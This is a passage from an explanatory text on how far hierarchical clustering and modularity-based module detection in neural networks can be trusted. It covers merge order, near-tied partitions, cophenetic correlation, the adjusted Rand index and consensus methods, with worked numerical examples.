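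When the merges also change the network, one merge can alter the distances between other units. In Chen and colleagues' Iterative Feature Merging, a merged unit's outgoing weights are the average of the original units' outgoing weights. These are the next layer's incoming weights, so a merge in one layer changes the distances between units in the next.

Suppose units 1 and 2 have the same incoming weights, and units 3 and 4 in the next layer have the same outgoing weights. Unit 3's incoming weights from units 1 and 2 are 1.0 and 0.8, and unit 4's are 0.8 and 1.0. The squared distance between units 3 and 4 is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. After units 1 and 2 merge, units 3 and 4 both have an incoming weight of 0.9, so the distance between them is zero.

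The stopping rule sets a separate threshold for each layer. If the thresholds are 0.1 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second, a procedure that starts with the first layer merges both pairs. One that starts with the second layer leaves units 3 and 4 separate, then merges units 1 and 2. Unless this second procedure returns to the second layer, it produces a larger network than the first. The first order is better here because units 1 and 2 have identical activations, which means units 3 and 4 are duplicates. A researcher reading the merges as a hierarchy would need to check both orders or keep revisiting the layers until nothing changes.

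### Finding the source of a difference

Two runs of a clustering method can disagree for several reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Possible source | Test | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Shuffle the units or layers and rerun. For a small tree, list every tree that the ties allow. | Data, linkage rule and starting partition |
| Linkage rule | Rerun with a different rule. | Data and treatment of ties |
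| Random start | Rerun from new starting partitions. | Data and order of steps |
| Input sample | Recalculate the activations on new inputs and cluster again. | Network and procedure |
| Training | Train new networks from different random weights and cluster each one. | Training data, inputs and procedure |

The order of the units contains no information about what the network does, so any difference it causes comes from the procedure. Other disagreements can be meaningful. Two linkage rules may give different trees because they define distance differently, and both trees may be informative. Two trained networks may have different modules because they learned different solutions.

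It makes sense to shuffle the order of the units first. If the clusters change a lot when only the order changes, similar changes between input samples or trained networks don't show that the inputs or the training matter.

When the starting partition is random, shuffling the neurons changes that partition as well as the order of visits, even with the same random seed. The seed produces the same sequence of numbers, but after a shuffle those numbers go to different neurons. To test only the effect of order in IterD, a researcher would assign each neuron to its starting module first and then shuffle the order of visits.

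A few reruns in different orders may miss some of the possible trees. Fernández and Gómez describe earlier work in psychology that clustered two datasets in many random orders and often needed a large number of attempts to find the best trees. If a different tree appears for one order in a hundred, 100 random shuffles will miss it 37 per cent of the time. Listing all the tied trees avoids this problem but soon becomes impractical.

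Yu and colleagues could have split their 7,000 texts in half and run IterD on each half to test the effect of the inputs. Both runs would use the same neurons, so the modules would be easy to compare. Comparing modules after retraining is harder, because neuron 17 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. One option is to run both networks on the same inputs and match the neurons with the most similar activations.

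Carlsson and Mémoli describe a way to compare trees without labels. For trees of the same size, it considers every way of matching the units of one with those of the other and uses the one that makes the heights agree best. They extend this to trees of different sizes. For trained networks, however, this only shows whether the trees have similar shapes. Two trees could agree perfectly even if the branch for wheels in one is matched with the branch for faces in the other.

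### Measuring agreement

Cophenetic correlation is a simple way to compare two trees that contain the same units. The cophenetic distance between two units is the height at which they first join the same cluster. Fernández and Gómez define the correlation as a comparison of these heights with the original distances, which shows how faithfully a tree represents the data. The same calculation can compare the heights in one tree with those in another.

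These two uses can give very different impressions. The table shows the cophenetic distances in the two trees for the units at 0, 1, 2 and 3.1.

| Pair | Original distance | Tree that joins 1 and 2 first | Tree that joins 2 and 3 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.1 | 2.05 | 2.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.05 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.1 | 2.05 | 2.1 |
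| 3 and 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The first tree has a correlation of 0.61 with the original distances, and the second has 0.54, so by this measure they fit the data about equally well. But their correlation with each other is −0.12, which shows that two trees can each fit the data moderately well without agreeing on the hierarchy.

A high correlation between two trees can also be misleading. In a balanced tree, about half of all pairs of neurons are joined only at the top, so the correlation depends heavily on the largest division. Two trees might have the same largest division but differ in most of their small clusters. Cutting both trees at several levels and comparing the clusters at each level can show whether this has happened.

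The adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for chance groupings, is suitable for that comparison and for methods such as IterD that return partitions without a tree. For example, the partitions {{1, 2}, {3, 4}} and {{1, 2, 3}, {4}} have one within-cluster pair in common, 1 and 2. The first partition has two such pairs and the second has three, out of six possible pairs, so the number expected in common by chance is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. The observed number is also 1, so the index is 0.

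The index would be less useful for the claimed hierarchy in Qwen, because partitions into 10 and 20 modules can't be identical and would score well below 1 even if they were perfectly nested. A better measure is the share of each small module's neurons that come from a single large module, compared with the share after shuffling the neurons while keeping module sizes fixed.

### Many partitions that score almost as well

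A method that searches for the best score has another problem if many different partitions score almost equally well. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) examines this problem for the modularity score Q, which Lange and colleagues used for their digit classifiers.

Suppose a graph has k equal modules with few links between them. Merging two of them reduces Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 modules. With 20 modules, there are at least 2¹⁹ (524,288) ways to combine connected modules, and many of them score nearly as well as the best. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules, so the best partition becomes harder to identify as the graph becomes more modular.

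The partition with the highest score may not be the most sensible one either. Good and colleagues describe a ring of 24 groups, each with five fully connected nodes, in which a single link joins each group to the next. Keeping the 24 groups separate gives a Q of 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.8712. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) adds that maximizing Q tends to break up large clusters as well as merge small ones.

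Graphs with a real hierarchy have this problem too. Suppose modules {a, b} and {c, d} each consist of two smaller modules. If all four smaller modules have similar connections to one another, regrouping them as {a, c} and {b, d} may hardly change Q. Good and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs with 256 nodes and a planted hierarchy. Nearly all the high-scoring partitions mixed modules from different levels, and many failed to separate the main branches.

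These partitions can differ in important ways, not just in their small modules. In a 482-node network of the chemical reactions in one bacterium, almost half the disagreement between high-scoring partitions concerned the two largest modules.

Good and colleagues expect other scoring functions to behave similarly. The balance score in IterD rules out one source of near-ties, because merging only some modules would make the sizes unequal, but near-ties could still come from grouping the modules differently. For example, 20 equal modules with equal numbers of texts could be combined into ten pairs in 654,729,075 ways, all with the same B. To support a hierarchy, one of these pairings would have to give a clearly higher ξ than the rest. If several were nearly as good, "Creative Writing" might join "Formal Writing" in one run and "Translation" in the next.

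### Keeping only what recurs

Consensus methods address this by combining many runs. They usually count how often each pair of units ends up in the same cluster and keep the pairs that are together in most runs. In the example with a tie, units 1 and 2 are together in both two-cluster partitions, and every other pair is together in at most one. The consensus therefore groups units 1 and 2 and leaves the positions of the others uncertain.

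A consensus between the full trees is stricter because it keeps only the clusters that appear in both. One tree contains the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the other contains {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Units 1 and 2 are grouped together in both trees before the final merge, but the only shared cluster of more than one unit is the whole set, so the consensus keeps none of the hierarchy.

Another approach is to remove the fewest units needed for the trees to agree on the rest. Fernández and Gómez note that this works only when there are few trees and the researcher knows all of them. There may also be more than one such set of units, and the removed units have no place in the final hierarchy.

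Suppose a researcher counts how often each pair is grouped together and links every pair above 50 per cent. If A and B are together in 60 per cent of runs, and so are B and C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C are together in only 20 per cent. It is safer to require every pair in a group to pass the threshold. Agglomerative clustering on the counts can also bring back the original problem. Ten runs allow only 11 possible values for each pair, so ties would be common, as they were among the grapevines.

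The runs also have to sample the alternative partitions fairly. Good and colleagues searched for a high Q in the bacterial network using Louvain, a fast method, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse partitions along the way. In one measure of the resulting modules, the Louvain partitions varied less than half as much as those from simulated annealing. A consensus based only on Louvain would therefore make the modules look more certain than they are.

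### When the procedure always gives the same tree

The order of the units doesn't affect the result of a fixed linkage rule when there are no ties. Fernández and Gómez confirm that, without ties, joining one pair at a time gives the same tree as merging ties together. There is only one such tree, so anyone who uses the same rule on the same data will get the same result. This is an advantage over IterD, whose result can depend on the order even when no two options are tied.

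Getting the same tree again shows only that the procedure is deterministic. Good and colleagues advise particular caution with deterministic methods, because a single answer doesn't show how many alternatives are nearly as good. In the example with units at 0, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.3, Ward's method produces the same inferior pair of clusters every time.

A tree that remains stable across new inputs and retraining has passed much harder tests, but it may still describe the wrong thing. For example, it could reliably group units by what activates them without showing whether the network uses them. An unstable tree doesn't always mean that the network lacks structure, either; different runs might cut GPT-2's circle of weekdays in different places.
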